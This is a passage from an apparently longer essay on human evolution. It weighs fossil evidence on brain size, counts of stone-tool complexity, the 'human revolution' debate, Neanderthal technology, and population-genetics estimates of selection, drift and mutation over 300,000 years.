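Pope's account assumes that larger brains were better and that selection favoured them. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, question whether selection pushed steadily towards larger brains. They compared the outer shape and size of 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls with the predictions of six models of evolution. For the main change in braincase shape on the way to *Homo sapiens*, a random walk, in which increases and decreases are equally likely, received 96% of the support, and gradual selection in one direction received less than 4%. For braincase size, the best model was stability around a fixed average.

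The skulls plainly grew, yet a model of stability fitted best. This may be because the lineage had only six groups, the earliest represented by two skulls, and because the comparison penalises models with more parameters. Without that penalty, gradual selection fitted the main trends in shape better. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that they may have too few groups to test the more complex models properly, and that points on the outside of a skull partly reflect bone unrelated to the brain.

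Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, asked instead whether chance could have produced so much growth. Under random drift alone, the variance in the natural logarithm of brain size is e × t/N, where e measures heritable variation, t is the number of generations and N is the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding adults. Their values of e = 0.009, t = 74,000 and N = 5,000 give a variance of 0.133 and a standard deviation of 0.365, so drift would typically multiply or divide brain size by about 1.4. The actual increase was 3.4 standard deviations, which should happen by chance about once in 2,200 cases. In a second model, which allows new mutations to add variation, the chance was about one in 50. A smaller population would make drift more plausible.

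These results conflict less than they seem to. A random walk can be fitted with steps of any size, so a good fit doesn't show that drift could have produced steps of the fitted size. Selection that often changed direction could leave the same pattern. Roseman and Auerbach also find that the average selection needed over the long run was very weak, about 0.01 on a scale where studies of wild populations average around 0.3. So selection probably enlarged the brain, weakly or intermittently. The calculation doesn't show what advantage the larger brains gave.

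### The last 300,000 years

Most of the growth in brain size happened before *Homo sapiens* appeared. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, studied digital casts of the braincases of 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils. The oldest, from about 300,000 years ago, already fell within the range of brain sizes found in people today. Average size may still have changed. Gingerich's second phase of growth lasts until about 10,000 years ago, and Puschel and colleagues find growth within *Homo sapiens*. But even growth at the long-term rate would add only about 13% over 300,000 years, little more than one standard deviation among living people.

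Early Homo sapiens braincases were long and low, while those of living people are round, with bulging sides and a fuller back. Neubauer and colleagues found that the shape changed gradually and reached the modern range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Neanderthals evolved larger brains but kept the long braincase of their ancestors, as Hubbe and Harvati describe.

Some researchers think the rounder shape reflects a reorganised brain, because art and complex tools became more common in roughly the same period. Such a reorganisation would count against Pope's argument that the brain's architecture barely changed while culture developed rapidly. It would only weakly support a late genetic step, since the shape changed gradually over tens of thousands of years.

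The braincase may instead have changed because the face became smaller. The face and the base of the skull keep growing for years after the brain has nearly stopped, and Zollikofer and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, used this difference in timing to separate the two causes. If the brain had changed shape, the difference should already appear in the braincases of young children from early populations, but if the face was responsible, it should appear only later in childhood. The researchers compared fossil children and adults from Herto in Ethiopia and from Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel with living people. The children's braincases resembled those of modern children, and only the adults' differed. They concluded that the brain had not changed substantially in 200,000 years.

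This is good evidence against inferring mental abilities directly from the shape of an adult skull, but it comes from very few children. It also concerns only the outer form of the brain, and brains of the same shape can be wired differently. Genes that affect brain growth offer a separate test.

### Have brains shrunk recently?

DeSilva and colleagues (2021), in *When and why did human brains decrease in size?*, analysed nearly 1,000 fossil and modern skulls. They found that the increase in brain size sped up 2.1 and 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies needed less brain tissue because they could rely on knowledge held by the group.

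Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) replied that most of the skulls were very recent and that few came from the centuries around the supposed fall. When they reanalysed the data, they found no decline in the last 30,000 years.

Other work supports a decline in brain size but not its proposed date. Gingerich finds a slight reduction since the end of the last ice age, nearly 12,000 years ago, and Hubbe and Harvati find smaller braincases in later and recent *Homo sapiens*. *Why did the human brain size evolve* (2025) compares fossils with a mathematical model of how brains grow and use energy. The model produces a fall of about 20 grams, starting about 180,000 years ago, far earlier than the decline seen in skulls. A decline since the ice age is plausible, but a sudden one 3,000 years ago is poorly supported. None of these studies finds that brains grew during the last 10,000 years, so larger brains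 cannot explain writing, cities or science.

### What size says about ability

In living people, brain size predicts test scores only weakly. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave et al., 2019) compared brain scans and test results from more than 13,000 British adults and found a correlation of about 0.19. Differences in brain size therefore account for less than 4% of the variation in scores. People whose brains are one standard deviation above average, or about 10% larger, would score about 3 points higher on average on a typical IQ scale.

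Brain size can be weakly linked to learning ability within a species and still be strongly linked to it between species. Puschel and colleagues found a similar pattern for body size, which predicts brain size well between hominin species but hardly at all within them. A human adult with a 1,350 cm³ brain and an *Australopithecus* with a 450 cm³ brain differ far more than any two healthy adults today, and it would be surprising if that difference had no effect on what they could learn.

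Neanderthals are harder to explain by brain size alone. Their brains were about as large as those of *Homo sapiens* and, on Puschel and colleagues' figures, grew faster. Tattersall and colleagues find that brains enlarged independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. If brain size were enough, the other lineages should eventually have developed repertoires like ours, unless small populations or early extinction prevented it. Large brains may have been necessary for what *Homo sapiens* later did, but they did not guarantee it.

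Not every lineage evolved a large brain. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain volume of roughly 460 to 610 cm³ and lived between about 335,000 and 236,000 years ago, at the same time as early *Homo sapiens*. *Homo floresiensis*, a very small hominin from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain volume of about 430 cm³ and survived until at least 60,000 years ago. Gingerich and Weber both exclude these two species from their main analyses, which makes the hominin trend towards larger brains look more consistent than it was.

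Archaeologists found stone tools with *Homo floresiensis*, so toolmaking did not require a brain much larger than a chimpanzee's. Weber notes that no stone tools are associated with *Homo naledi*. Some researchers claim that it buried its dead, but others dispute the evidence. Both small-brained species survived for a long time beside larger-brained relatives, but their survival does not show how well they could learn.

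The fossils therefore support Pope on brain size, if "smoothly" allows for changes of pace and for pauses too short to detect. They do not show that ability grew the same way. A change in the connections between brain regions could make language or imitation much easier without altering skull volume. Extra brain tissue might also have served sight or the control of a larger body and added little to learning.

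## Stone tools, fire and symbols in the archaeological record

Archaeologists rely mainly on stone tools for evidence of what hominins had learned, because skulls don't preserve it and stone survives from every period since toolmaking began. If culture accumulated very slowly for most of hominin history and much faster later, as Pope's account requires, at some date the tools should become too complicated for one person to invent. If that date is well before 300,000 years ago, accumulation began in an earlier species than *Homo sapiens*.

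### Counting the steps in a stone tool

A knapper makes a stone tool by striking flakes from a lump of stone called the core. The scars on the core and the discarded flakes preserve much of the order of the work, so archaeologists can often reconstruct it. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, compared such reconstructions from the whole history of toolmaking. Their sample had 62 manufacturing sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert.

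They measured complexity in procedural units, each of which is one technique that a knapper may use to turn raw stone into a finished tool. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023) defines 33 of them. Some prepare the core, for example by heating the stone so that it flakes better or trimming the edge where the next blow will land. Others remove a flake, with a hard hammer, a softer one, a punch or steady pressure. Most of the rest reshape the flake afterwards, for example by working both of its faces or cutting a stem at its base. To score a sequence, the researchers read a published description of the tools and marked each unit as present or absent, following a codebook that set out what counted as enough evidence.

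The score is the number of units present:

C = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₃₃

Each x is 1 if the knapper used that technique and 0 if not. Using a technique fifty times counts the same as using it once, so the score measures the variety of techniques in a sequence, not how long the work took or how difficult each technique was.

The oldest tools have very low unit counts. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), an earlier version of the analysis with 56 sequences, counts two units at Lomekwi in Kenya and seven at Nyabusosi in Uganda. Hominins at Lomekwi struck stone on an anvil with a hard hammer 3.3 million years ago. The Nyabusosi tools date to about 1.8 million years ago.

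### The rise after 600,000 years ago

To decide which tools required cumulative culture, Paige and Perreault needed to know how complex a technology can become without it. They took one set of comparisons from other primates. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, fish for termites with brush-tipped probes. Paige counts five steps in making a probe, such as fraying the end by pulling it through the teeth, and a sixth in restoring a worn brush. Chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, which counts as two steps. The probe count is generous because it pools every step that observers saw in the group, and perhaps no single chimpanzee performs all six.

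The other comparisons come from experiments with people. In one, the experimenters struck flakes from randomly chosen suitable points on a core, with no plan for the finished shape. They still produced some handaxes and some cores that looked carefully prepared, and the most complex of these sequences counts as five units. Other experiments used people who had never knapped. Scores across all the comparisons range from one to six units, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

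| Period or comparison | Procedural units per sequence |
|---|---|
| Apes, novices and random flaking | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives a maximum of 19 instead of 18. Paige's dissertation also gives 19, for stone blades made in Finland about 10,000 years ago.

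Paige and Perreault date cumulative culture to about 600,000 years ago because the sequences are significantly more complex than the comparisons only after that date, which is also when complexity begins to rise quickly. They treat the date as a minimum, since hominins could have accumulated other kinds of knowledge earlier. The date falls within the range of estimates for the last common ancestor of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, so both species may have inherited cumulative culture instead of developing it separately.

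Complexity grew unevenly. In Paige's counts, the maximum reached seven units about 1.8 million years ago and stayed there for roughly a million years. By about 500,000 years ago, knappers at Boxgrove in England were making thin handaxes that took nine. The maximum then rose to 15 before the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago, and to 19 after it. Because growth continued after the long plateau, the pattern looks more like a change in rate than a step.

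Paige also tried to date the change of pace. He divided the record into intervals of 100,000 years and counted how far the maximum rose in each one. He treated these increases as a Poisson process, a standard model for counts of rare events, with one average before some date *k* and another after it:

- increase per interval ~ Poisson(λ) before *k*
- increase per interval ~ Poisson(α) after *k*

The model gives a 90% probability that *k* falls between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. That range includes dates long before the first *Homo sapiens* and dates after the main spread out of Africa. When Paige allowed for errors in the ages and the counts, the range also included some dates as early as 2.7 million years ago. When he removed recent sites until they were as sparse as the old ones, the range covered almost the whole history of toolmaking, although the last million years remained the most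 likely period. So stone tools became more complex, but it is unclear when the rise sped up.

### Objections to the counts

Only 12 of the 56 sequences in Paige's dissertation are more than about 770,000 years old. If one sequence in 20 had been unusually long in every period, a sample of 12 would include at least one of these 46% of the time, and a sample of 44 would do so about 90% of the time. The longest sequence in the later sample would therefore probably be longer even if toolmaking had not changed. But the median also doubled, from five units in the early sample to ten between 770,000 and 12,000 years ago, and a larger sample does not by itself raise the median.

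Paige and Perreault acknowledge that the full dataset also has nothing from Asia, South America or West Africa, partly because they needed a detailed style of report that is less common in some research traditions. They did not record how many artefacts each site produced, even though rare techniques are easier to find in large collections. Archaeologists who describe a site with handaxes may also pay little attention to the simpler cores found beside them, which would make the toolmakers' usual work look more complex than it was.

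Layers that built up over many generations can also mislead archaeologists. If two groups used the same cave centuries apart, an archaeologist may combine their techniques into one long sequence that neither group performed. Researchers also define terms differently. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a study of Jaljulia in Israel, warns that some of the apparent variation between sites may reflect different definitions of a "prepared core".

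Some doubt that researchers have measured technological complexity well enough to say that it increases at all. *Complexity and technological evolution* reviews data on canoes, bicycles, steam engines and other technologies, as well as a 2013 study by Perreault and colleagues that introduced procedural units. It concludes that none of the datasets meets the standards for a proper test, even leaving aside whether the examples are representative.

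A higher score also need not mean a harder task. Making a flake from a prepared core involves more units than making a handaxe, but it may be more forgiving. The knapper shapes the core in advance so that one blow will detach a flake of roughly the intended form. In *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?* (2025), Sterelny and the archaeologist Peter Hiscock argue that this can make the work easier, because the knapper can correct a mistake by preparing the core again. With a handaxe, almost every blow matters and there are fewer chances to recover.

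Another group of researchers measured complexity by counting the hidden stages in the work rather than listing techniques (Emory University, 2021). These stages, such as roughing out a handaxe and then refining it, help to predict the knapper's next action, just as knowing the weather helps to predict whether someone will take an umbrella. This method captures some of the organisation that a simple count of techniques misses, but it requires a record of each movement, which archaeologists can obtain only from living knappers.

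The date of 600,000 years also depends on how far a toolmaking sequence must exceed the comparisons to count as unusually complex. Paige's dissertation treated the seven units at Nyabusosi as more than apes or random flaking could achieve, and so dated unusually complex tools to about 1.8 million years ago. One miscounted technique would remove that difference. The later paper requires a statistically significant difference, which is safer but gives a later date.

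Hominins may also have built up knowledge that left no trace in stone. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter and took no part in the research, told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures could have begun earlier than 600,000 years ago. By about 2 million years ago, hominins had spread into Eurasia, where they had to learn about unfamiliar plants, animals and seasons. More than a million years ago, they were hunting large animals or driving other predators off carcasses. Sterelny and Hiscock think this required knowledge that took generations to gather, and point to European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. This is a reasonable argument for some early accumulation, but it is less direct than a count of tools because nobody can tell how much each generation learned for itself.

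Toolmaking seems to have continued without a long break. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined the dates of African sites from the Oldowan, the early tradition of simple cores and flakes, and found no gap large enough to suggest that hominins had lost the skill. This continuity could reflect unbroken teaching or repeated invention, since a simple flake is easy enough to rediscover.

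### The "human revolution" and its critics

Behavioural modernity means a set of behaviours, including the making of symbols, ornaments and complex tools, that archaeologists once thought had appeared together. In the "human revolution" account, they appeared about 50,000 years ago. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* quotes the archaeologist Richard Klein, who argues that undeniable art and ornaments appear only 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, and that full language probably appeared then too.

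Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in 2000 that the supposed elements of the revolution appear piecemeal in Africa over a far longer time. Later discoveries have strengthened their case. The dates in the table come mostly from *Reconsidering the link*.

| Evidence | Place | Years ago | Likely makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carved mussel shell | Java | 540,000–440,000 | *Homo erectus* |
| Stone tools attached to handles | Africa | At least 280,000, perhaps 500,000 | Uncertain |
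| Joined timbers | Kalambo Falls, Zambia | 476,000 | Uncertain |
| Ochre, a red pigment | Olorgesailie, Kenya | 295,000 | *Homo sapiens* or direct ancestors |
| Heat-treated stone | Pinnacle Point, South Africa | About 160,000 | *Homo sapiens* |
| Pierced shell beads | North Africa | 142,000 | *Homo sapiens* |
| Pierced shell beads | Southern Africa | 80,000–70,000 | *Homo sapiens* |
| Paintings of wild pigs | Sulawesi, Indonesia | 45,500 | *Homo sapiens* |

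These dates span more than 400,000 years, and only the paintings fall close to the supposed revolution. The timbers at Kalambo Falls are about 175,000 years older than the Jebel Irhoud fossils. Shaping them to fit together took planning, but wood rarely survives, so archaeologists cannot tell whether such structures were common. At Olorgesailie, people used ochre and stone from far away at about the time of the earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils. They may have travelled for the stone or obtained it by exchange.

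It is less certain what these objects reveal about the mind. People can use ochre as an adhesive, an insect repellent or camouflage as well as for decoration. According to *Reconsidering the link*, personal adornment may use different brain systems from speech, so beads are doubtful evidence of language. Sterelny and Hiscock add that people can learn what a symbol means by simple association. If everyone in a group carries shields with a certain ochre pattern, a child will soon connect the pattern with the group.

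This argument weakens both sides, because if people could make beads without a modern mind, then beads of any age, including those from 142,000 years ago, cannot show whether their makers had one. The early finds still rule out the simplest version of the revolution, in which nobody could make ornaments, pigments or multi-part tools until about 50,000 years ago.

The dispute lasts partly because it mixes the question of when people first did something with the question of when they did it often. A single early example can show that someone had the ability, but not how many people used it. Kelly and colleagues found that symbolic objects became more frequent after 45,000 years ago. That increase can be real even if every kind of object is much older.

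Sterelny and Hiscock draw on Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will's 2023 reassessment of the African evidence for the view that a basic set of skills spread widely across Africa early in the Middle Stone Age, the period from about 300,000 to 30,000 years ago. These skills included preparing cores, fitting handles to tools and obtaining stone from fairly distant places. Later innovations were more regional, and many disappeared after a few thousand years. *Reconsidering the link* lists Scerri and Will among the researchers who doubt that behavioural modernity is a useful concept.

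### Techniques that disappeared and returned

Southern Africa has the best examples of this pattern. At Varsche River, people made flasks from ostrich eggs and heated stone in a distinctive way between about 90,000 and 80,000 years ago. Later finds there resemble those from other sites in the region.

The Still Bay tradition followed, from about 75,000 to 70,000 years ago. Its best-known site is Blombos Cave, on the south coast of South Africa. Still Bay people used red pigment, carved bone, made beads from sea shells and shaped spearheads by pressing small flakes from heated stone, a technique called pressure flaking. The Howiesons Poort tradition came some time later. Its people made beads from ostrich eggshell and tipped their weapons with small, standardised pieces of stone. Pressure flaking appears again much later in other parts of the world, and the makers of the Finnish blades with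 19 procedural units used it too.

A one-way genetic step does not predict this, because a useful mutation that has spread through a population does not normally vanish after 5,000 years, or about 185 generations, and then return. If the Still Bay depended on such a mutation, its makers' descendants should still have had it when the tradition ended. The loss of a technique therefore shows that people could have an ability without using it in a particular way, so the absence of beads or fine spearheads at older sites is poor evidence that people there could not have made them.

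Known differences between living or recent peoples show that genetic differences are not needed to explain differences in tools. Sterelny and Hiscock point out that people in northern Australia made axes with ground edges and handles tens of thousands of years ago, while people in the south did not, although nothing prevented travel between the two regions. Few archaeologists would explain this by a difference in intelligence. If groups with different genes had repeatedly replaced one another, traditions would have come and gone with their makers, but this explanation needs a separate genetic difference for each change in tools, and nobody has found one.

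An earlier genetic change could still have made all these techniques possible without ensuring that anyone used them. It would have to be older than the first technique that depended on it. If heating stone to improve it required the new ability, for example, the change must have happened by about 160,000 years ago. That is too early for the "human revolution" but compatible with a step near the origin of the species. Traditions came and went, which is good evidence that tools don't directly track ability but much weaker evidence against an earlier step.

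Sterelny and Hiscock think that tools and ways of life gradually became less dependent on what individual brains could do. They accept that brains improved, and that the large-brained ancestors of 800,000 years ago had skills that the first *Homo* could not have mastered. But they argue that by the Middle Stone Age, the size of social networks, the time available for learning and the existing stock of techniques explain the changes at least as well as better brains do. They present this as the simpler explanation, which researchers should keep until better evidence rules it out, and do not claim to have shown that brains stayed the same.

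### Did Neanderthal technology stand still?

Comparing *Homo sapiens* with Neanderthals is a more direct way to test whether capability rose in a step when *Homo sapiens* originated. The evidence conflicts with both claims in one version of that account, which are that Neanderthal technology stood still for half a million years and that *Homo sapiens* technology accelerated from the start.

Neanderthals regularly made points and other flakes with the Levallois method, an elaborate way of preparing cores. Scientific American reports that their Levallois points were more complex than the blades *Homo sapiens* made at about the same time. Paige cites other research that measured complexity by how many smaller goals a toolmaker has to complete within larger ones. That research found Levallois work more complex than the later blade methods.

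Neanderthals also made tar from birch bark about 200,000 years ago and used it as glue. Some researchers infer that they had mastered a difficult process like distillation, but others disagree. Ochre appears at Neanderthal sites between 250,000 and 200,000 years ago, not very long after Olorgesailie. Archaeologists have also reported Neanderthal cord and ornaments. Hand stencils and dots in Spanish caves may be more than 64,800 years old, which would make Neanderthals the likely artists, but the dating is disputed. Even without the cave art, the other finds rule out complete stasis.

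Paige compared 11 toolmaking sequences used by *Homo sapiens* before the end of the last ice age with six used by Neanderthals or *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier large-brained species.

| Measure | *Homo sapiens* | Neanderthals and *H. heidelbergensis* |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural units per sequence | 7–15, median 10 | 9–13, median 10.5 |
| Number of sequences | 11 | 6 |
| Kinds of stone technology per site collection | 1–14, median 8 | 4–12, median 6.5 |
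| Number of collections | 104 | 18 |

There is no sign of a difference between the two groups in procedural units. If both groups had the same distribution of scores, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 56% of the time. But one group has only six sequences, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

The lower rows instead use the number of kinds of core and tool in a collection, out of a list of 21. On this measure, the probability is only 2%. Paige calls the difference not significant, but it is significant by the usual 5% threshold, so *Homo sapiens* may have had a somewhat wider range of stone technology. The comparison covers many places and periods, and does not show whether a difference in brains was responsible.

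The highest values for *Homo sapiens* are less informative than they look, because larger samples tend to contain more extreme cases. Even if the groups did not differ, there would be an 11/17 (65%) chance that the most complex sequence came from *Homo sapiens*, and a 104/122 (85%) chance that the most varied collection did.

The record also gives little support to the claim that *Homo sapiens* began with a large jump in ability. On Sterelny and Hiscock's account, many of the regional innovations in Africa date from between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago, and the pace quickened again after about 100,000 years ago. If so, about 7,400 generations passed between the species' first fossils and that later acceleration. A large jump at the species' origin would most naturally have produced the acceleration sooner, unless something else held people back for most of that time.

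*Homo sapiens* eventually had more varied tools and lived in more kinds of habitat than Neanderthals. But Sterelny and Hiscock note that archaeologists have been narrowing the gap between Neanderthals and the *Homo sapiens* of the same period, and that most of the remaining differences are of degree. They expect Neanderthals to have changed in similar ways, but to a lesser extent, partly because their groups were probably smaller and less connected. Neanderthals also needed more food per person, which may have left less time for children to learn and for adults to experiment.

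### The record at 600,000, 300,000 and 50,000 years ago

The best evidence for cumulative culture about 600,000 years ago comes from tools that are hard to learn to make. According to research that Paige cites, modern learners need more than a hundred hours of practice, with spoken teaching, to make handaxes like those from Boxgrove. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also dates the earliest evidence for cumulative culture to the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago, but without counting steps. It argues that people today cannot learn to make some late handaxes, or to attach stone to a handle, by observation alone. This supports Paige and Perreault's broad conclusion, though the period it gives is hundreds of thousands of years long.

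Fire became more important in the same period. Hominins at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel probably used it about 780,000 years ago to make poisonous plants safe to eat. Arizona State University describes hearths, controlled fire and domestic spaces as consistent features of the Middle Pleistocene. But keeping a fire alive is easier than lighting one, and early hominins may have depended on natural fires. Sterelny and Hiscock infer from the regular use of fire in the Middle Stone Age that people could by then light it reliably. Much of the skill lies in choosing fuel, siting the fire and controlling its heat, which successive generations could learn to do better. Firelight also gave people more time after dark to make things and learn from each other.

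The change about 300,000 years ago coincides roughly with the first fossils of *Homo sapiens*. In much of Africa, handaxes and other large cutting tools nearly disappeared, while prepared cores and tools with handles became common. The timing fits a step in ability at the origin of the species, although people had already used all the main techniques, but rarely. For example, toolmakers at Kathu Pan in South Africa were striking blades from prepared cores about 500,000 years ago.

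There are two plausible reasons why these techniques took so long to spread. They may have been so difficult that only a few individuals could master them until hominin brains improved. Or more hominins may have been capable of learning them, but only with too much time and effort. Sterelny and Hiscock compare them to the first metal knives and clay pots, which were often prestige goods because few people could make them. When few adults make a tool, children have little chance to watch or practise, and the skill can be lost if a few people die. As more people learn it, they find simpler methods and better ways of teaching it. Both explanations predict a few early examples followed by widespread use, so the tools alone are not enough to choose between them.

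By about 50,000 years ago, or within the next few tens of thousands of years, people lived much as foragers have in recent centuries. Sterelny and Hiscock list bows, harpoons, fitted clothing, shelters, musical instruments and rock art, along with indirect evidence of boats. Regional traditions also lasted longer and differed more from one another than before. The main exceptions are very large joint projects. Extensive fish traps, long fences for driving game and boats that required hundreds of person-days of skilled work date from the last 12,000 years or so.

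Stone tools are a poor guide to this later growth. In Paige's data, Twin Rivers in Zambia, which is about 200,000 years old, has the most kinds of stone technology of any site, with 17. No site from the last 12,000 years has more than 16, although people in that period also had farming, pottery and metal.

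## How much genetic change 300,000 years allow

Stone tools cannot show whether brains kept improving after *Homo sapiens* appeared. Selection can produce small changes that add up over 11,000 generations, although its slight effect in each generation is a common reason for doubting that there was enough time. How much ability could have improved depends on whether the improvement came from many small genetic differences that people already carried or required particular new mutations.

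### Selection on many small differences

Many genes with small effects influence traits such as height and brain size. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects parents reliably pass on. The selection differential measures how strongly selection acts within one generation. It is the average of the individuals who go on to reproduce, minus the average of everyone before selection. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, a textbook chapter, derives the "breeder's equation", which connects the two:

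R = h² × S

R is the response (the change in the average from one generation to the next), h² is the heritability, and S is the selection differential. In 1897, for example, plant breeders in Illinois had corn that averaged 4.78% oil and bred from plants that averaged 5.2%, so S was 0.42. The next generation averaged 5.1%, a response of 0.32, which implies a heritability of about 0.76. Breeders continued this selection for over a century, and by 2004 the corn averaged 22.1% oil.

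If heritability (h²) and the selection differential (S) stay constant, the total change over n generations is n × h² × S. Suppose that average learning ability rose by one standard deviation, or 15 points on a typical IQ scale, in 10,000 generations, slightly fewer than the species has had. That is 0.0001 standard deviations per generation, so with a heritability of 0.5, the selection differential would have to be 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 standard deviations. Nobody knows how heritable learning ability was in early *Homo sapiens*, but even with a heritability of 0.25, the differential would only have to be 0.0004.

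Selection of this strength is extremely weak. If a group of people of average ability had 10,000 surviving children, an equally large group one standard deviation above average would have 10,002. Selection requires the fewest deaths when only the individuals with the lowest trait values fail to reproduce. *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution* (Lande, 1976) gives a formula for this case, which implies that about one person in 20,000 would have to die or stay childless in each generation because of low ability. Lande applied the formula to the teeth of fossil horses and other mammals, where about one such death per million animals was typically enough.

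### How strong and how steady selection is

Biologists have measured much stronger selection in the wild. *The strength and form of natural selection on transcript abundance* estimated selection on 18,717 transcripts, the RNA copies that cells make of active genes. The median strength was 0.047 standard deviations, about 235 times the 0.0002 needed here. That median ignores direction, and measurement error inflates it. Selection favoured higher levels of some transcripts and lower levels of others, and the average across all transcripts was close to zero.

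Selection on a single trait can also change direction. LibreTexts describes a finch population in the Galápagos where selection reversed several times within a few decades. The 0.0002 is therefore best read as a long-term average. Selection with a strength of 0.05 in every generation would produce that average if it favoured higher ability in just 50.2% of generations and lower ability in the rest.

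Even so, selection need not have favoured ability on average. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) finds that in Britain today, genetic scores that predict more education and higher earnings also predict fewer children.

Apparent selection can also fail to produce evolution. In *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population*, larger female salmon did better (a selection strength of 0.23) and body size was heritable, but the population did not evolve to be larger. One possible reason is that good conditions make some animals both larger and more successful, whatever their genes. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* tested for this in wild birds. Heavier birds survived better (a strength of 0.108), but the estimate for the genetic part of body mass was slightly negative (−0.025), though very uncertain.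 Similarly, well-fed children might learn more and survive more often without any change in the next generation's genes.

Heritability may not stay constant either. Chance removes a fraction 1/(2N) of genetic variation in each generation, where N is the effective population size, according to notes on the limits to selection from ICTS (2024), a research centre in Bangalore. A conventional figure for early humans is 10,000. At that size and without new mutations, about 61% of the variation would remain after 10,000 generations, and the same selection would raise ability by 0.8 standard deviations instead of one. Mutation replaces some of the lost variation. Lande adds that heritability often stays nearly constant in breeding experiments that change a trait's average by several standard deviations.

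### What chance alone could do

Averages also drift without any selection, because each generation inherits a random sample of its parents' genes. For the variance that this produces after t generations, Lande gives the general form of the formula that Roseman and Auerbach applied to brain size:

variance of the average = h² × σ² × t/N

Here σ² is the variance of the trait among individuals, which is 1 if ability is measured in standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.5, 10,000 generations and an effective population size of 10,000, the variance of the change in average ability is 0.5, and its square root is about 0.7. So chance would typically move average ability up or down by about 0.7 standard deviations, with either direction equally likely. A rise of at least one standard deviation would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

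| Time available | Generations | Selection differential needed for a rise of 1 SD | Typical drift, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the first *Homo sapiens* | 10,000 (rounded) | 0.0002 | 0.7 |
| Last 100,000 years | 3,700 | 0.0005 | 0.4 |
| Last 50,000 years | 1,850 | 0.0011 | 0.3 |
| Since farming began | 400 | 0.005 | 0.14 |

SD stands for standard deviation. The actual drift since farming began would have been much smaller, because populations grew far beyond 10,000. But even in those 400 generations, a rise of one standard deviation needs selection only about a ninth as strong as the median for transcripts.

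Drift of 0.7 standard deviations would also require that ability made no difference to survival. Lande shows that even weak selection for an intermediate value keeps the average close to that value. If people one standard deviation from it had 0.5% fewer children, the average would stay within about 0.14 standard deviations of it 95% of the time.

This kind of selection also limits how much a population evolves in the time available, because the population may reach the best level quickly and then stop. LibreTexts describes fossil sticklebacks from a Nevada lake bed, where a newly arrived population evolved rapidly towards new trait values and then fluctuated around them for most of the next 15,000 years. Red deer stranded on Jersey shrank from about 200 kg to 36 kg within 6,000 years, or about 1,200 generations. Human ability could have kept rising over 300,000 years only if the best level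 had kept rising too.

### Waiting for a new mutation

A change that depends on one new mutation is harder to fit into the time. The mutation has to arise, survive its first generations and then spread. The usual calculation rests on three assumptions:

- 10,000 breeding adults form one well-mixed population.
- Each copy of the mutation gives its carrier 1% more surviving children.
- Any given position in the genome mutates in 1.25 of every 100 million copies that parents pass on.

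Spreading is the fast part of genetic change. In a population of N people, a mutation with advantage s takes about 2 ln(2N)/s generations to go from a single copy to nearly everyone. With N = 10,000 and s = 0.01, that is about 2,000 generations, or 54,000 years. Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, gives the formula for organisms with one copy of each gene; people have two, so 2N replaces N here. The formula ignores chance, which makes it inaccurate when a mutation is very rare or almost universal (Charlesworth 2019, *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*). Stephan also gives a version that includes chance, which shortens the time to about 1,200 generations because the mutations that survive tend to be those that happened to multiply quickly at first.

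Most helpful mutations disappear soon after they arise, for instance because their few carriers die young or have no children. A formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, which *fixation of new alleles* sets out, gives a new mutation a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone. For a 1% advantage, that is 2%. The expected number of successful mutations per generation is therefore:

2NμL × 2s

*Probabilities of fixation* gives the first part, the supply of new mutations. The mutation rate is μ, and L is the number of positions where a mutation would help. If there is only one such position, the mutation arises about once in 4,000 generations, but one that spreads arises only about once in 200,000 generations. That is 5.4 million years, most of the time since the split from the chimpanzee line.

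| Different mutations that would help | Average wait for a successful one, in generations | Expected successes in 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 50 |

If 100 different mutations would each give the same advantage, the average wait for a successful one falls to 2,000 generations. The first would then take about 2,000 more to spread to nearly everyone, finishing after about 4,000 generations, or 108,000 years. About five successful mutations would be expected in 300,000 years, and about four would have finished spreading, because any that started in the last 2,000 generations would still be underway. One specific mutation therefore probably could not have arisen and spread in that time, but several from a large set could have.

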